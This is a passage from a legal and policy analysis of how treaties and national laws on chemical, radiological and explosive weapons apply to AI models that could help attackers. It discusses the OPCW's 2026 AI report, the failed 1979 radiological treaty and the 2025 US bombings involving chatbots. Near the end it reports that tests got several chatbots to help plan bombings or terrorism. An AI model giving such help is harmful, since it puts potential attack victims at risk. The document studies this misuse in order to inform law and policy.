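The Convention bans the development of chemical weapons but does not define "develop". Article II describes a weapon as a physical thing, either a chemical or a device, and a molecular structure on a screen is neither. Article I omits research from its list of forbidden acts, and Article II lists it among the peaceful purposes the Convention allows. A lawyer could therefore argue that work on a computer is only research, and that development begins when someone makes or tests a chemical.

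The wider meaning of "develop", which includes design, is the better reading. The Convention bans production separately, so the ban on development must cover something that happens before production, and design is the obvious candidate. Engineers drawing a new aircraft would say they were developing it long before anyone cut metal. The preamble also speaks of excluding completely the possibility that anyone will use chemical weapons. If design never counted as development, a state could design candidate nerve agents for its army on computers and claim that it had developed nothing until a chemist made the first batch, which would be a strange result for a treaty with that aim.

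Even under the wider meaning, the 2022 experiment was not a breach, because a breach still depends on purpose. The researchers wanted to show a danger to people whose job is to guard against it, which is research and arguably a protective purpose too. The condition that types and quantities be consistent with the purpose applies to actual chemicals, and the researchers made none. The experiment therefore did not violate that condition, even if a strict critic might say that a warning needed only a dozen molecules, not 40,000.

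The OPCW's expert group recommends that the organisation's staff consider using AI tools to map molecules similar to known warfare agents, predict their toxicity, and look for ways of making them that current controls would miss. Since the OPCW exists to uphold the treaty, the group evidently saw no legal difficulty in such work when its purpose is protective. The same reasoning covers a developer's safety staff when they ask a model about chemical weapons to test whether it refuses.

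Purpose can be hard to prove, however, and it can change. A list of toxic molecules made for a conference would be just as useful to someone who stole it to make a weapon. The thief's further work on it would be illegal and could be punished, but the law would not have required the researchers to secure the list.

### Is a capable model a form of assistance?

A model that can design poisons is not itself a chemical weapon under the Convention. Article II covers equipment only if it is specifically designed for use directly in connection with firing or releasing chemical munitions, and neither drug-design models nor chatbots are designed for that.

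The ban on assisting anyone "in any way" is harder to apply. Read literally, it covers any help that makes a difference. That would include a chatbot's answer that nobody at the company knew about, but also a publisher's chemistry textbook and the sale of a computer to the attacker. Few governments can have thought they were agreeing to a ban that broad, although the drafters did choose sweeping words, and the harm to victims is the same whatever the company knew.

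Assisting people in a forbidden act more naturally means helping them while knowing what they are doing. General international law takes this approach when one state helps another to break the law. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, the helping state is responsible only if it knew the circumstances. Section 229 also requires knowledge.

A developer usually knows that someone may try to misuse its model. No chemical weapons case has addressed whether that knowledge is enough to make the developer an accomplice, but the Supreme Court considered a similar question about terrorism in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). The families of attack victims argued that social media companies had aided the Islamic State group because they knew its members used their services. The Court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies had offered the group the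 same service as everyone else and had not knowingly taken part in the attack. This was a civil case under another statute, so it does not settle how a court would read section 229, but it suggests that a developer would not become an accomplice merely by offering a model to the public, even one that safety tests had shown to be dangerous.

The company's position could change once it learned what a particular user was planning. If an analyst read a flagged conversation and concluded that the user was planning a gas attack, but the company kept the account open and let the model go on helping, a prosecutor would have a plausible case that the company knowingly assisted. A company that monitors its users is more likely to acquire such knowledge than one that doesn't. American courts sometimes treat deliberate blindness as knowledge, but poor monitoring alone does not amount to deliberate blindness.

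Governments themselves still have a duty under Article VI to restrict toxic chemicals to permitted purposes. A government could reasonably conclude that this duty obliges it to make companies check who uses their molecular design software, or block certain requests. It could also conclude that criminal law and controls on chemicals are enough. The Convention leaves the choice of measures largely to each state, so a developer has no duty to build safeguards until a national legislature creates one.

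### Why inspectors do not see computation

Under Article VI, the declarations and inspections required of a chemical plant depend on which chemicals it handles and how much. The schedules range from chemicals with almost no peaceful use to those that industry makes in bulk. A plant must declare its production of the bulk chemicals in Schedule 3 above 30 tonnes a year. Plants that make unlisted organic chemicals generally become subject to the rules at 200 tonnes. In November 2026, the UK told members that it welcomed the return to 241 Article VI inspections in the revised 2027 budget (Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*).

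A molecular design stored on a server does not trigger the Convention's declaration or inspection requirements. A new molecule is covered by the lists only if it belongs to a listed family. Even designing a listed chemical involves no production to declare, and an office with computers does not count as a chemical plant. The system works this way because its designers wanted to detect military-scale weapons programmes, which need factories, and because chemical companies would not have accepted inspectors in every research department.

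Under Article IX of the Convention, a member that suspects another of a breach can demand a challenge inspection of any facility or location on the suspected member's territory, which could in principle include a laboratory's computers. But the inspected state may protect secrets unrelated to the accusation, and the accusing state must first know which site to inspect. No state requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years.

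Controls on ingredients and equipment, including export lists, still apply to anyone who tries to make the chemical, but the OPCW working group warns that controls on purchases may provide only partial information if a customer can outsource the physical work to a laboratory. It also notes that thousands of molecules similar to known warfare agents may be as lethal but fall outside current controls. The general purpose criterion covers all of them, but it does not help a customs officer check a shipment against a list.

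### The OPCW working group on AI

The OPCW's scientific advisers had been following AI for years before chatbots became popular. Their 2018 report to the Convention's members included a section on big data and AI. In July 2024, Director-General Fernando Arias announced a temporary working group on AI under the organisation's Scientific Advisory Board. Its mandate, which ran through 2025, was to identify AI's potential benefits and risks for the Convention and how the OPCW could use it.

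The group had 15 members from 14 countries, drawn from the advisory board, universities, and the technology and chemical industries. Catharina Müller-Buschbaum of the advisory board chaired it. The members met twice in The Hague and once in Shanghai, held video meetings every two weeks for most of the year, and heard 26 presentations, half of them from invited experts. The European Union and the United States contributed funding, and China hosted the Shanghai meeting.

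The group's report, published in March 2026, found that synthesis software, which suggests how to make a given molecule, can lower the technical barriers to planning and save time. Making chemical weapons used to require a great deal of practical knowledge that chemists acquire only through experience. Software can now supply part of the planning, but the report does not claim that it replaces laboratory skill. Some companies sell the software to large firms under contract, while others offer it to the public with few or no checks on users. Anyone can download the open-source tools and run them on their own computer, where no company can monitor the requests.

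The report also covers laboratories that customers use remotely. In a "cloud laboratory", the customer sends instructions over the internet and machines at the provider's site carry out the experiment. The report cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, that identified 15 organisations offering such services. In a "self-driving laboratory", software also chooses the next experiment based on the last result. Both could help honest scientists who have no laboratory of their own. They could also separate the person planning the work from the place where the chemistry happens, which would weaken some of the signs investigators look for.

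The working group is measured about how soon this will matter. Automated laboratories remain most common in advanced research, and a review it cites calls the safety and security concerns manageable if institutions act early. Remote laboratory providers can also refuse suspicious orders and keep a record of each order, which investigators would not have for a chemist working alone.

Some of these warnings are based on evidence from biology. The report relies repeatedly on a paper about AI and synthetic biology when it discusses how AI may make complex tasks easier for people with less training, and what signs of misuse might look like. Its suggestion that companies test models for dangerous abilities before release also comes from work on biological models, as the group acknowledges. Biology and chemistry have enough in common for the comparison to be useful, but making a toxic chemical presents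 different practical problems from growing a microbe, so conclusions about one may not hold for the other.

### The six recommendations on outside risks

The report makes 16 recommendations. Most of the later ones concern the OPCW's own use of AI, for example to process declarations or train inspectors. The first six deal with monitoring and outside contacts:

1. The OPCW should keep assessing AI developments after the group's mandate ends, through its staff, expert meetings or new focus groups.
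2. It should formally monitor automated laboratories, work with their leading developers, and learn to evaluate the risks through technical exercises.
3. It should strengthen its ties with other bodies that work on AI safety and ethics, including UN organisations and non-governmental groups.
4. It should keep a current list of companies that offer AI synthesis tools, with special attention to those open to the public without checks, and make them aware of the risks.
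5. It should build partnerships with AI developers, chemists, publishers and journals.
6. It should draw up a list of warning signs that national authorities can use to recognise misuse of AI, such as unusual patterns of requests on synthesis platforms.

The fourth recommendation, a list of tools, is the most practical of these because persuading companies to check their customers requires knowing which companies don't. The group proposes that companies verify users' identities before giving access to advanced features, screen requests for especially dangerous chemicals, and test their models before release. It stresses that inclusion on the list would not be an endorsement. The OPCW would also have to guard the list, since people seeking to make weapons could use it to find tools without safeguards.

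The sixth recommendation does not require companies to report warning signs in requests to a synthesis platform or chatbot, even though they see the pattern first. National authorities cannot see those requests unless they have a legal way to get the records. The list of warning signs would still help companies that want to cooperate, and police who have already seized a suspect's computer.

The partnerships in the fifth recommendation come closest to the channel between developers and the OPCW that Sofi called for, although he wanted the industry to be required to use it.

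### What the OPCW can do, and what it cannot

The OPCW may study AI, list vendors, publish warning signs, train national officials and talk to companies. It may also contribute to technical standards, and the group suggests certification standards that would help prevent misuse of AI in chemistry. The OPCW cannot impose a standard, but a standard can still have force if governments or large customers insist on it.

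The OPCW cannot compel a developer to do anything, as Sofi pointed out, and the OPCW report states that the organisation has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI. The working group was not in a position to propose a new mandate either. According to the slides in the OPCW's *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the group kept to scientific and technical questions and left political ones to the Director-General and the member states.

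The OPCW's staff have limited freedom even in their core work. Members have alleged chemical attacks in Sudan's civil war, but Arias told the Council in March that his staff had "no authority to act on its own initiative" in such a situation. The OPCW must wait for a substantiated request from its members before it can investigate a suspected chemical attack, so it is unlikely to gain the power to inspect a software company on its own authority.

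The Conference of the States Parties, the OPCW's main decision-making body, could declare at its annual meeting that designing a toxic chemical for use as a weapon counts as development under the Convention, even if nobody has made the chemical. The Conference can adopt decisions on how members understand the existing text. In 2021 it decided, over Russia's objection, that spraying people with chemicals that act on the central nervous system does not count as law enforcement under the Convention. Formally amending the Convention would be very difficult, because a single negative vote at an amendment conference blocks the change. The Conference could also ask members to report what they require of companies that offer synthesis software. Such a decision would not bind the companies directly, but it would remove the doubt about whether "develop" covers design alone and put some pressure on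 governments to act.

### What happened after the report

Arias told the Executive Council on 10 March 2026 that the report was already on the OPCW's website, but that the Scientific Advisory Board still had to adopt it formally and he would then have to endorse it. An OPCW press release the next day called it a "landmark report", according to the catalogue in the Sussex Harvard Information Bank's *OPCW institutional documents*. The report that the press and Sofi were soon citing was at that stage a working group's advice, not yet the OPCW's position.

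The Board's next session was due from 5 to 8 May 2026, according to the OPCW's *Summary of the Third Meeting* (2025). The Director-General normally publishes a response to the Board's advice. In June 2025, for example, the OPCW (2025) issued a response to the session held that April. No equivalent response to the AI report appears to have come out by December 2026. Sabrina Dallafior, a Swiss diplomat, succeeded Arias in July 2026, and the change of leadership may have delayed the response.

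The Conference of member states met in The Hague from 23 to 27 November. TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* lists the main business as the 2027 budget, elections to the Executive Council, a report on how members carried out the Convention in 2025, and cooperation on peaceful chemistry. Speakers mentioned AI, but there is no sign that the Conference adopted a decision on it. Speakers had raised similar concerns at the November 2025 Conference. The Republic of Korea's *Agenda Item 21* (2025) drew attention to the dual nature of AI, and Kiyaei and Roul's *NGO Statement on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Chemical Weapons* (2025) called for proactive measures in a statement on behalf of civil society.

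The UK made the most concrete suggestion in 2026. In November it said that AI "may also alter proliferation risks" and that the OPCW should anticipate the changes instead of reacting to them. It wants the Sixth Review Conference, in 2028, to make substantial reforms to verification. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*, in October, the UK had already asked members to update the system in light of new technology. It did not propose in either statement that inspectors examine AI models or that developers report to the OPCW, and the November statement has much more about Russia, Syria and Sudan than about AI.

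Members hold a review conference about every five years. The Scientific Advisory Board has prepared a report on science and technology for each one since the first, according to the OPCW's *Response to the Report of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2023). The Board was already discussing its approach to the 2028 conference in the spring of 2024 (OPCW, 2024). Its report for that conference will almost certainly cover AI. Governments are much less certain to agree on any action on AI, since the review conferences of 2018 and 2023 both ended without an agreed final document, largely because of disputes over Syria and Russia.

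The timetable is also slow compared with the technology. By 2028, six years after the drug-design experiment, the software it used will be outdated. Governments do not have to wait for the conference, because Article VII already requires them to pass national legislation.

### Russia's proposal for another treaty

Russia's proposal for a separate treaty on chemical terrorism predates the current wave of AI. Sergei Lavrov, the foreign minister, presented it on 1 March 2016 to the Conference on Disarmament, the 65-state body in Geneva that negotiates arms control treaties. Russia later widened the proposal to include biological terrorism. Lavrov argued that the Chemical Weapons Convention deals mainly with states, while groups such as Islamic State were by then making and using chemical weapons in Syria and Iraq. He also presented the proposal as a way to revive the Conference, which had not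 completed a treaty since the nuclear test ban of 1996.

Western governments doubted there was a gap to fill, because Article VII, Resolution 1540 and the 1997 convention on terrorist bombings already covered chemical weapons in private hands. Supporters could fairly answer that many states had not passed adequate laws, but it was not obvious that a new treaty would make those states legislate when the old ones had not. The Western governments also thought the OPCW was the right place to deal with the subject. In 2017 its Executive Council adopted a decision on non-state actors that called on members to put the existing Convention fully into national law.

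Procedure and politics also kept negotiations on Russia's proposed treaty from starting. The Conference on Disarmament works by consensus, so any member can block negotiations. Many governments also distrusted Russia because it was defending the Syrian government against findings that it had used chemical weapons, and in 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of the international team identifying those responsible. The Salisbury attack in 2018 made it even harder for Russia to present itself as the sponsor of a new treaty on poison.

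The proposal would probably have added little on AI even if it had succeeded. Treaties against terrorism require states to punish attackers and those who knowingly help them, to prosecute or extradite suspects, and to share evidence. The duty to share evidence could be useful when a user in one country asks a model in another for help and the only record is on the developer's servers. But a developer that neither knew of the plan nor wanted it to succeed would not commit the offence, just as it does not under section 229.

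## Radiological weapons: a treaty proposed in 1979 and never concluded

When Russia presented its plan for a chemical terrorism treaty to the Conference on Disarmament, the Conference had already spent more than a decade on another treaty that was never concluded, on radiological weapons. In 1948 a UN commission had named four kinds of weapon of mass destruction: atomic, chemical, biological and "radioactive material weapons". It also allowed for future weapons of comparable effect. By 1979 there were treaties or negotiations on the first three kinds, but no treaty on radiological weapons.

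Few governments at first saw a need for a treaty on radiological weapons. After Malta raised radiological warfare at the UN in 1969, the Netherlands studied it for the negotiators in Geneva and concluded that it had little practical significance. The case for a treaty grew stronger as nuclear power spread, because radioactive material was accumulating at sites around the world. The United States suggested an agreement in 1976 and began talks with the Soviet Union the next year. Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev confirmed at their June 1979 summit that they had agreed on the main elements, and their ambassadors presented a joint proposal in Geneva on 10 July.

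### What the proposal would have banned

The Committee on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Fortieth Meeting* (1979) contains the two ambassadors' speeches explaining the text (the Committee became the Conference in 1984). Parties would have promised not to develop, produce, stockpile, otherwise acquire or possess, or use radiological weapons. The proposal defined such a weapon as "any device specifically designed to employ radioactive material by disseminating it" to cause destruction, damage or injury through the radiation from its decay. The definition also covered radioactive material specifically designed for that use, but it excluded nuclear explosives.

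The words "specifically designed" could exclude a radioactive source from a hospital, which is designed to treat patients. The sponsors dealt with this in a separate paragraph that banned deliberately spreading any radioactive material to cause harm, whether or not it met the definition of a weapon. The American ambassador, Adrian Fisher, gave the example of scattering material from spent reactor fuel to make an area impassable or force people out of a town.

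The 1979 proposal had no provision as broad as the Chemical Weapons Convention's general purpose criterion. A state that kept unaltered medical radioactive sources and planned to scatter them would apparently have broken no rule until it scattered them.

Parties would also have promised not to "assist, encourage, or induce" anyone else to do what the treaty banned. They would have had to prevent the loss or diversion of radioactive material and prohibit activities contrary to the treaty. There would have been no routine inspections. A committee of experts would have looked into doubts about compliance, and a party could have complained to the Security Council, where both sponsors had a veto.

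If the treaty were in force today, a government that used an AI model to design a dirty bomb for its army would probably violate it, on the same reading of "develop" that applies to chemical weapons. A government that knowingly gave a terrorist access to a model for that purpose would violate the ban on assistance. But the proposal did not regulate information itself, and a company would have had no duty under it if an attacker used the company's model without the company's knowledge.

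### Why the talks failed

Fisher hoped the Committee might finish in time for the General Assembly's session that autumn. The two governments also submitted a draft resolution supporting the treaty to the Assembly, *Conclusion of an international convention prohibiting the development, production, stockpiling and use* (1979). Negotiators were still working on the treaty in 1992. Jerzy Zaleski, a former secretary of the Conference, describes the negotiations in a background paper for the UN's disarmament research institute (Zaleski, *New Types and Systems of WMD*, 2011).

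The main dispute was over attacks on nuclear facilities. In 1980 Sweden argued that the treaty should also cover deliberate damage to a nuclear installation, since bombing one could release radioactive material just as a radiological weapon would. Israel's air strike on an Iraqi reactor near Baghdad in June 1981 made the issue urgent for some governments. Others objected that the addition would greatly expand a modest treaty and delay it.

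The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions already restricts attacks on nuclear power stations, but it does not mention research reactors such as the one Israel bombed, and the United States has never joined it.

Negotiators tried treating the two subjects separately in 1982, together in 1984 and separately again in 1987. They could not agree on whether to protect all facilities or only some, such as civilian ones, those above a certain power, those under international safeguards, or those in developing countries without nuclear weapons. Some delegations also wanted the treaty to deal with nuclear disarmament, which the sponsors had deliberately left out.

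By 1992 the draft was well advanced, but negotiators still had not agreed on its scope or on the definition of a radiological weapon. That December the General Assembly passed another resolution in support, *Prohibition of the development, production, stockpiling and use of radiological weapons* (1992), without a vote, but the negotiating committee never met again.

The second obstacle was doubt that radiological weapons mattered. Zaleski describes a widely held view that they are useless against an army because they incapacitate soldiers slowly, leaving the enemy time to retaliate, and contaminate ground the attacker may want to cross. He even questions whether the subject should stay on the Conference's agenda. This doubt probably did more damage to the treaty than the quarrel over reactors, because hardly any government wanted the treaty enough to trade something to settle that quarrel.

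The military argument does not apply to terrorists, who have no troops to move through the area and may want panic more than casualties. In 1995 Chechen militants left a small amount of radioactive caesium in a Moscow park without dispersing it, apparently to frighten people. Germany asked the Conference in 2002 to reconsider the subject because of dirty bombs, but nothing followed.

### The attempt to restart talks in 2023

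The United States revived the idea in 2023 with a resolution that the UN General Assembly adopted on 4 December by 164 votes to 4, with 13 abstentions. In *Radiological weapons* (2023), the Assembly calls on all states not to use such weapons and not to develop, produce or stockpile devices or materials for them. It also urges the Conference on Disarmament to negotiate a binding ban that, "as an initial step", would cover only use by states.

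In the earlier committee debate, summarised in the UN press release *First Committee Chair, Concluding Session, Says World without Bedrock Treaties Banning Weapons*, Iran proposed that the future treaty also ban development, production and stockpiling, as the United States had proposed in 1979. The committee rejected Iran's amendments by 60 votes to 15, with 78 abstentions. Latvia, speaking for a group of sponsors, said a ban on use alone would avoid the complications of a broader negotiation. Egypt abstained on the resolution, partly because states had no agreed definition of a radiological weapon and partly because it thought the humanitarian consequences could not compare with those of weapons of mass destruction. Mexico voted in favour but saw no point in sending the matter back to a Conference that had not fulfilled its mandate for 25 years.

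A narrower treaty that banned only the use of radiological weapons might be easier to agree on, but it would cover much less of what AI could contribute. A model would help a weapons programme mostly with design and planning. A state could use a model for both, and build the weapon, without breaking the treaty.

Events so far have supported Mexico's scepticism. In 2024 the Conference set up five working groups, called subsidiary bodies, each of which met for one day, according to the yearbook of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). One covered radiological weapons and two other agenda items. It met informally on six days in 2025, as the Conference on Disarmament (2025) reported to the Assembly, and its draft report went through four revisions. UNODA's *Annual Reports to the General Assembly* lists an adopted report from that group for 2024 but none for 2025.

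Radiological weapons were still on the Conference on Disarmament's agenda for 2026. On 11 August, Iran's deputy representative, Reza Dehghani (2026), again called for a ban on every stage from development to use. Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and he compared attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities to the use of radiological weapons. The dispute that held up the 1979 proposal is therefore still unresolved.

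Dehghani also mentioned AI, and wanted states to deal with its risks by strengthening the existing biological, chemical and nuclear regimes. In its *Statement on New types of weapons of mass destruction, Transparency in Armaments* (2026), delivered the same day, the European Union also preferred strengthening existing instruments to duplicating them. That is sensible advice for chemical weapons, but there is no disarmament treaty on radiological weapons to strengthen.

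### The 2005 convention on nuclear terrorism

Existing law on radiological weapons is mostly directed at terrorists. The most important text is the International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 2005. It has been in force since 2007 and has more than 120 parties, including the United States, Russia and China.

Under Article 2, a person commits an offence by "unlawfully and intentionally" possessing radioactive material, or making or possessing a device, with intent to cause death, serious injury, or substantial damage to property or the environment. It is also an offence to use the material or device, or to damage a nuclear facility in a way that risks releasing radioactive material, either with such intent or with intent to force a government, organisation or person to do something. The convention also covers credible threats,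 attempts, and demands for material by threat or force.

This closes the gap in the 1979 definition. Someone who holds an unaltered medical source and means to scatter it immediately commits an offence under the convention, because liability depends on the holder's intent and not on what the source was made for.

The convention therefore covers a user who gets a plan from a chatbot and then acquires radioactive material for an attack. As with chemical weapons, it is less clear whether the convention covers a user who has only asked questions, because Article 2 does not make planning itself an offence.

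National law can punish planners before they acquire any materials. In 2006 a British court sentenced Dhiren Barot to life in prison for conspiracy to murder over plans that included a dirty bomb, although prosecutors accepted that he had acquired none of the materials. Barot had human accomplices, but someone who plots only with an AI model does not commit conspiracy, because the offence requires an agreement between people.

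The convention does not cover a developer that knew nothing of the plan, because here too an accomplice generally has to know about the crime. Article 2 also covers people who contribute in any other way to an offence by a group with a common purpose, but only if they do so intentionally and either aim to further the group's criminal purpose or know what it intends. A developer that knew of a lone attacker's plan could argue that one person is not a group, and a prosecutor would then have to rely on the ordinary law of accomplices.

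The convention addresses information in Article 7 rather than in its list of offences. The article requires states to take practicable measures to counter preparations for these crimes, including measures to prohibit the illegal activities of those who "knowingly provide technical assistance or information". This clause is hard to reconcile with Hare's claim that no treaty applies to AI and such weapons. It would cover a company's staff who knowingly let a model keep helping such an attacker, and the state would have a duty to act. But the clause applies to states, lets them decide what to make illegal, and does not cover help given unknowingly.

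Some national laws go further on information. In the United Kingdom, section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it a crime to collect or possess information likely to be useful to a terrorist, or to view it online, even if the person has no plan to attack anyone. A reasonable excuse is a defence, and safety staff at an AI company in London would need that defence for many of their files.

Article 4 of the convention excludes the activities of armed forces during an armed conflict, and the official activities of a state's military at other times, so far as other international law governs them. The convention states that this exclusion does not make unlawful acts lawful. The general laws of war would still forbid an army to scatter radioactive material over a city, because the effects would be indiscriminate, but they do not specifically ban developing or stockpiling radiological weapons.

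### Rules on nuclear material and radioactive sources

The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material dates from 1979, the same year as the US-Soviet proposal, and took effect in 1987. At first it mainly required states to guard nuclear material during international transport and to punish theft and misuse. An amendment agreed in 2005 and in force since 2016 also requires states to protect nuclear facilities and material in domestic use and storage, and to make sabotage of a facility a crime.

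The two 2005 texts, the nuclear terrorism convention and the amended convention, met part of Sweden's request because they provide for punishing individuals who attack nuclear facilities. But both exclude armed forces, which were Sweden's main concern.

It also covers a limited range of material. "Nuclear material" means plutonium and certain kinds of uranium. This definition would include the spent fuel in Fisher's example, but not caesium-137 or cobalt-60, which hospitals and industry use. Prosecutors would have to use some other law against a user who asked a model for help stealing a medical source.

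One principle of the amended convention is that states should protect the confidentiality of information whose disclosure could compromise the protection of nuclear material or facilities. The principle is aimed at secrets such as guards' plans. It could matter to a developer whose training data contained a leaked security plan, but it does not restrict general knowledge about radiation.

The Code of Conduct on the Safety and Security of Radioactive Sources, which the IAEA approved in 2003, applies to medical and industrial sources. Under the Code, states should license and inspect the more dangerous sources, keep a national register of the most dangerous ones, and have plans for recovering any that go missing. Additional guidance covers imports, exports and sources that are no longer in use. More than 140 states have told the IAEA that they support the Code, but it is not legally binding,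 so a hospital has to follow it only if national law requires it.

The Code contains no measures for AI developers, because it concerns those who hold or regulate radioactive sources. It can still hinder a user who has obtained dangerous advice, by making radioactive material harder to get.

The General Assembly continues to encourage such measures. India has sponsored a resolution every year since 2002 on keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists, according to the Permanent Mission of India's *Statement by India at the Conference on Disarmament* (2024). In 2024 France and Germany presented a draft that drew attention to protecting radioactive sources, including during armed conflict (United Nations). Neither text is binding on states, and Resolution 1540, which is binding, does not cover radiological weapons.

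### The American offence

Since 2004, Section 2332h of Title 18 of the US Code has made it a crime to knowingly produce, acquire, transfer, possess, import, export or use a weapon "designed or intended to release radiation or radioactivity" at a level dangerous to human life. It also covers other devices that can endanger life in this way and are designed or intended to do so. The minimum sentence is 25 years, or 30 for using the weapon or for possessing it and threatening to use it. If someone dies, the sentence is life. The section exempts conduct under the authority of the US government, so it does not limit the government's own programmes.

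The first person convicted under this section was Glendon Scott Crawford, a mechanic from New York State who planned to kill Muslims with a powerful X-ray machine. Undercover agents gave him a machine they had disabled, and in 2016 a court sentenced him to 30 years in prison. An X-ray machine contains no radioactive material, so the 1979 proposal would not have covered it.

The case of Crawford's accomplice, Eric Feight, is closer to the problem of AI help. Feight built a remote control for the machine, knowing what the control was for. He pleaded guilty to providing material support to terrorists and received a sentence of about eight years. If Crawford had got the same technical help from a chatbot whose maker knew nothing of his plan, he would have been the only defendant.

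Section 2332h does not mention information. Someone who knowingly helps with the crime can be guilty as an accomplice, and a separate federal law on weapons instructions, best known from explosives cases, also covers radiological weapons. Liability under either depends on what the helper knew or intended. Secrecy law for nuclear weapon designs adds little, because most of the science behind radiological weapons has been in textbooks for decades.

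### Is it enough to guard the sources?

One view is that none of this matters much, because a radiological weapon is impossible without radioactive material. A skilled chemist may be able to make a poison from ordinary ingredients, but nobody can make caesium-137 that way. Governments can license radioactive material, count it and search for it with detectors. They can also pay hospitals to replace some sources with machines that contain no radioactive material, which permanently removes the danger from those sources. A rule on information would affect the medical physicists, firefighters and emergency planners who ask many of the same questions as an attacker, and it could not withdraw what is already in libraries.

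The other view is that the guarding of radioactive material is not good enough to rely on so heavily. States reported 4,390 incidents to the IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database between 1993 and the end of 2024, including 147 in 2024 alone. The incidents include thefts, losses, and material that turned up where it should not have been.

The IAEA connects only 353 of the incidents, about 8 per cent, with confirmed or likely trafficking or malicious use, and many others involved material too weak to do much harm. The total may still miss incidents, because reporting is voluntary and a state cannot report a theft it has not noticed. The figures show that control of the material fails regularly, but not how often dangerous material reaches someone who wants to misuse it.

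A 1987 accident in Goiânia, Brazil, supports both views. Scavengers took a radiotherapy source from an abandoned clinic, not knowing what it was, and four people died. Better control of the source would have prevented the accident, regardless of what anyone knew. But the accident also shows that dangerous material can reach people who do not recognise it, and an attacker in that position would have the material but lack the knowledge.

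The Amazon study described earlier gives the second view some support, because it confirmed a material improvement from AI help only for radiological plans. Gupta and colleagues required the plans to cover how the attacker would acquire the radiological material, so participants could not assume that they already had it. Still, we cannot tell from the study how many of them would have been stopped by physical security.

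The first view is right about priorities. Securing or replacing a dangerous source protects against every attacker, including those who never use AI, so a government with limited money should start there. But rules on information would be unnecessary only if sources were secure nearly everywhere. A ban on facts about radiation would be a bad rule, but requiring developers to test their models for radiological help, and to make them refuse it when a user appears to be planning an attack, would place little burden on medicine and industry. The two conventions, the IAEA's Code and section 2332h do not require such testing or refusal.

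## Explosives: two attacks in the United States and the law on instructions

Most of the evidence on AI and chemical or radiological weapons comes from experiments. For explosives, there are also police files, because two men who set off bombs in the United States in 2025 had asked chatbots questions beforehand. Both men died, so no court assessed how much the answers had helped them.

### Las Vegas and Palm Springs

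On New Year's Day 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army Green Beret, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. The truck, which he had loaded with pyrotechnic material and fuel, then exploded. Seven people suffered minor injuries, and the hotel was barely damaged. Police found that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. The sheriff, Kevin McMahill, called the use of generative AI a "game-changer", according to Michigan Public's *Man who exploded Cybertruck in Las Vegas used ChatGPT in planning* (2025). McMahill said he knew of no earlier US case in which ChatGPT had helped someone build a device.

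OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given information already public on the internet and had warned against harmful or illegal activities, according to SAN's *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan attack*. TRT World's *Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion suspect used ChatGPT to plan blast* noted that officials did not disclose ChatGPT's answers. Outsiders therefore cannot check either account, but "game-changer" looks too strong for what the police did disclose. The chatbot probably saved Livelsberger some time, but he was a trained soldier, a search engine could have told him whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, and the bomb did little harm to anyone but him.

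The bomb in Palm Springs, California, was far more destructive. On 17 May 2025 Guy Bartkus, who believed that people should not be born without their consent, blew up his car outside a fertility clinic there. He killed himself, injured several people and gutted the building. Officials called it possibly the largest bomb scene ever in Southern California, according to *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz, 2025).

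The Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* summarises the evidence about AI, which comes from an affidavit against an alleged accomplice, Daniel Park. Records from an AI chat application show that in January, nearly four months before the attack, Bartkus researched how to make powerful explosions. Three days later Park arrived at his house, stayed two weeks and, according to the affidavit, joined him in "running experiments" in a garage. Park had already shipped him a large quantity of an explosive precursor, and days before the bombing he paid for more.

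Prosecutors did not name the application, so no company had to explain itself publicly. They charged Park with material support for terrorism, but he died in federal custody in June 2025, before trial. If the allegations are true, Bartkus had a partner, a supply of chemicals and months of practice. The chatbot may have helped him at first, but the chemicals and the experiments look much more important.

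### Cases since then

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, has counted at least eleven extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI (*“Tell me how to make a bomb”: Terrorist use of conversational AI*, 2026). The ICCT also cites Cambridge University interviews in which Boko Haram militants described using chatbots to improve their operations.

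Several other cases involve bombs. In July 2025 federal prosecutors charged a Long Island man with making seven explosive devices, some of which he had thrown from a New York bridge. UNN's *Easier than buying gunpowder* reports that he told investigators he had learned how to make them from AI. According to McElroy's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026), the monitoring group Tech Against Terrorism found that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the deadly explosion in New Delhi in November 2025. In November 2026 a court heard that AI had encouraged a "doomsday prepper" who made an explosive device; the police raid on his home had forced the evacuation of 80 properties (Talker News, *Is ChatGPT to blame for doomsday dude building a bomb?*, 2026).

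A growing list of such cases is only limited evidence that chatbots help attackers. The list would grow even if the answers were useless, because chatbots are widely used and police now search for chat records as they once searched browser histories. Tests of the models are better evidence of what an attacker could get. According to ICCT, Tech Against Terrorism put terrorism-related prompts to 27 models and judged that a third of them gave useful help. In November, Meyer (2026) reported in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* that federal investigators posing as ordinary users had got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help plan a bombing. Neither test measured how close such help brings anyone to a working bomb.

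Researchers who study catastrophic misuse of AI mostly focus on threats other than explosives. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, 2026) treats the first major attack as still to come, and its nine predictions concern cyber, biological and chemical attacks. In November 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would require the Department of Homeland Security to assess and report each year on how terrorist groups use generative AI. The bill would not regulate AI developers, and the Senate had not voted on it when MeriTalk described it.

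### What section 842(p) forbids

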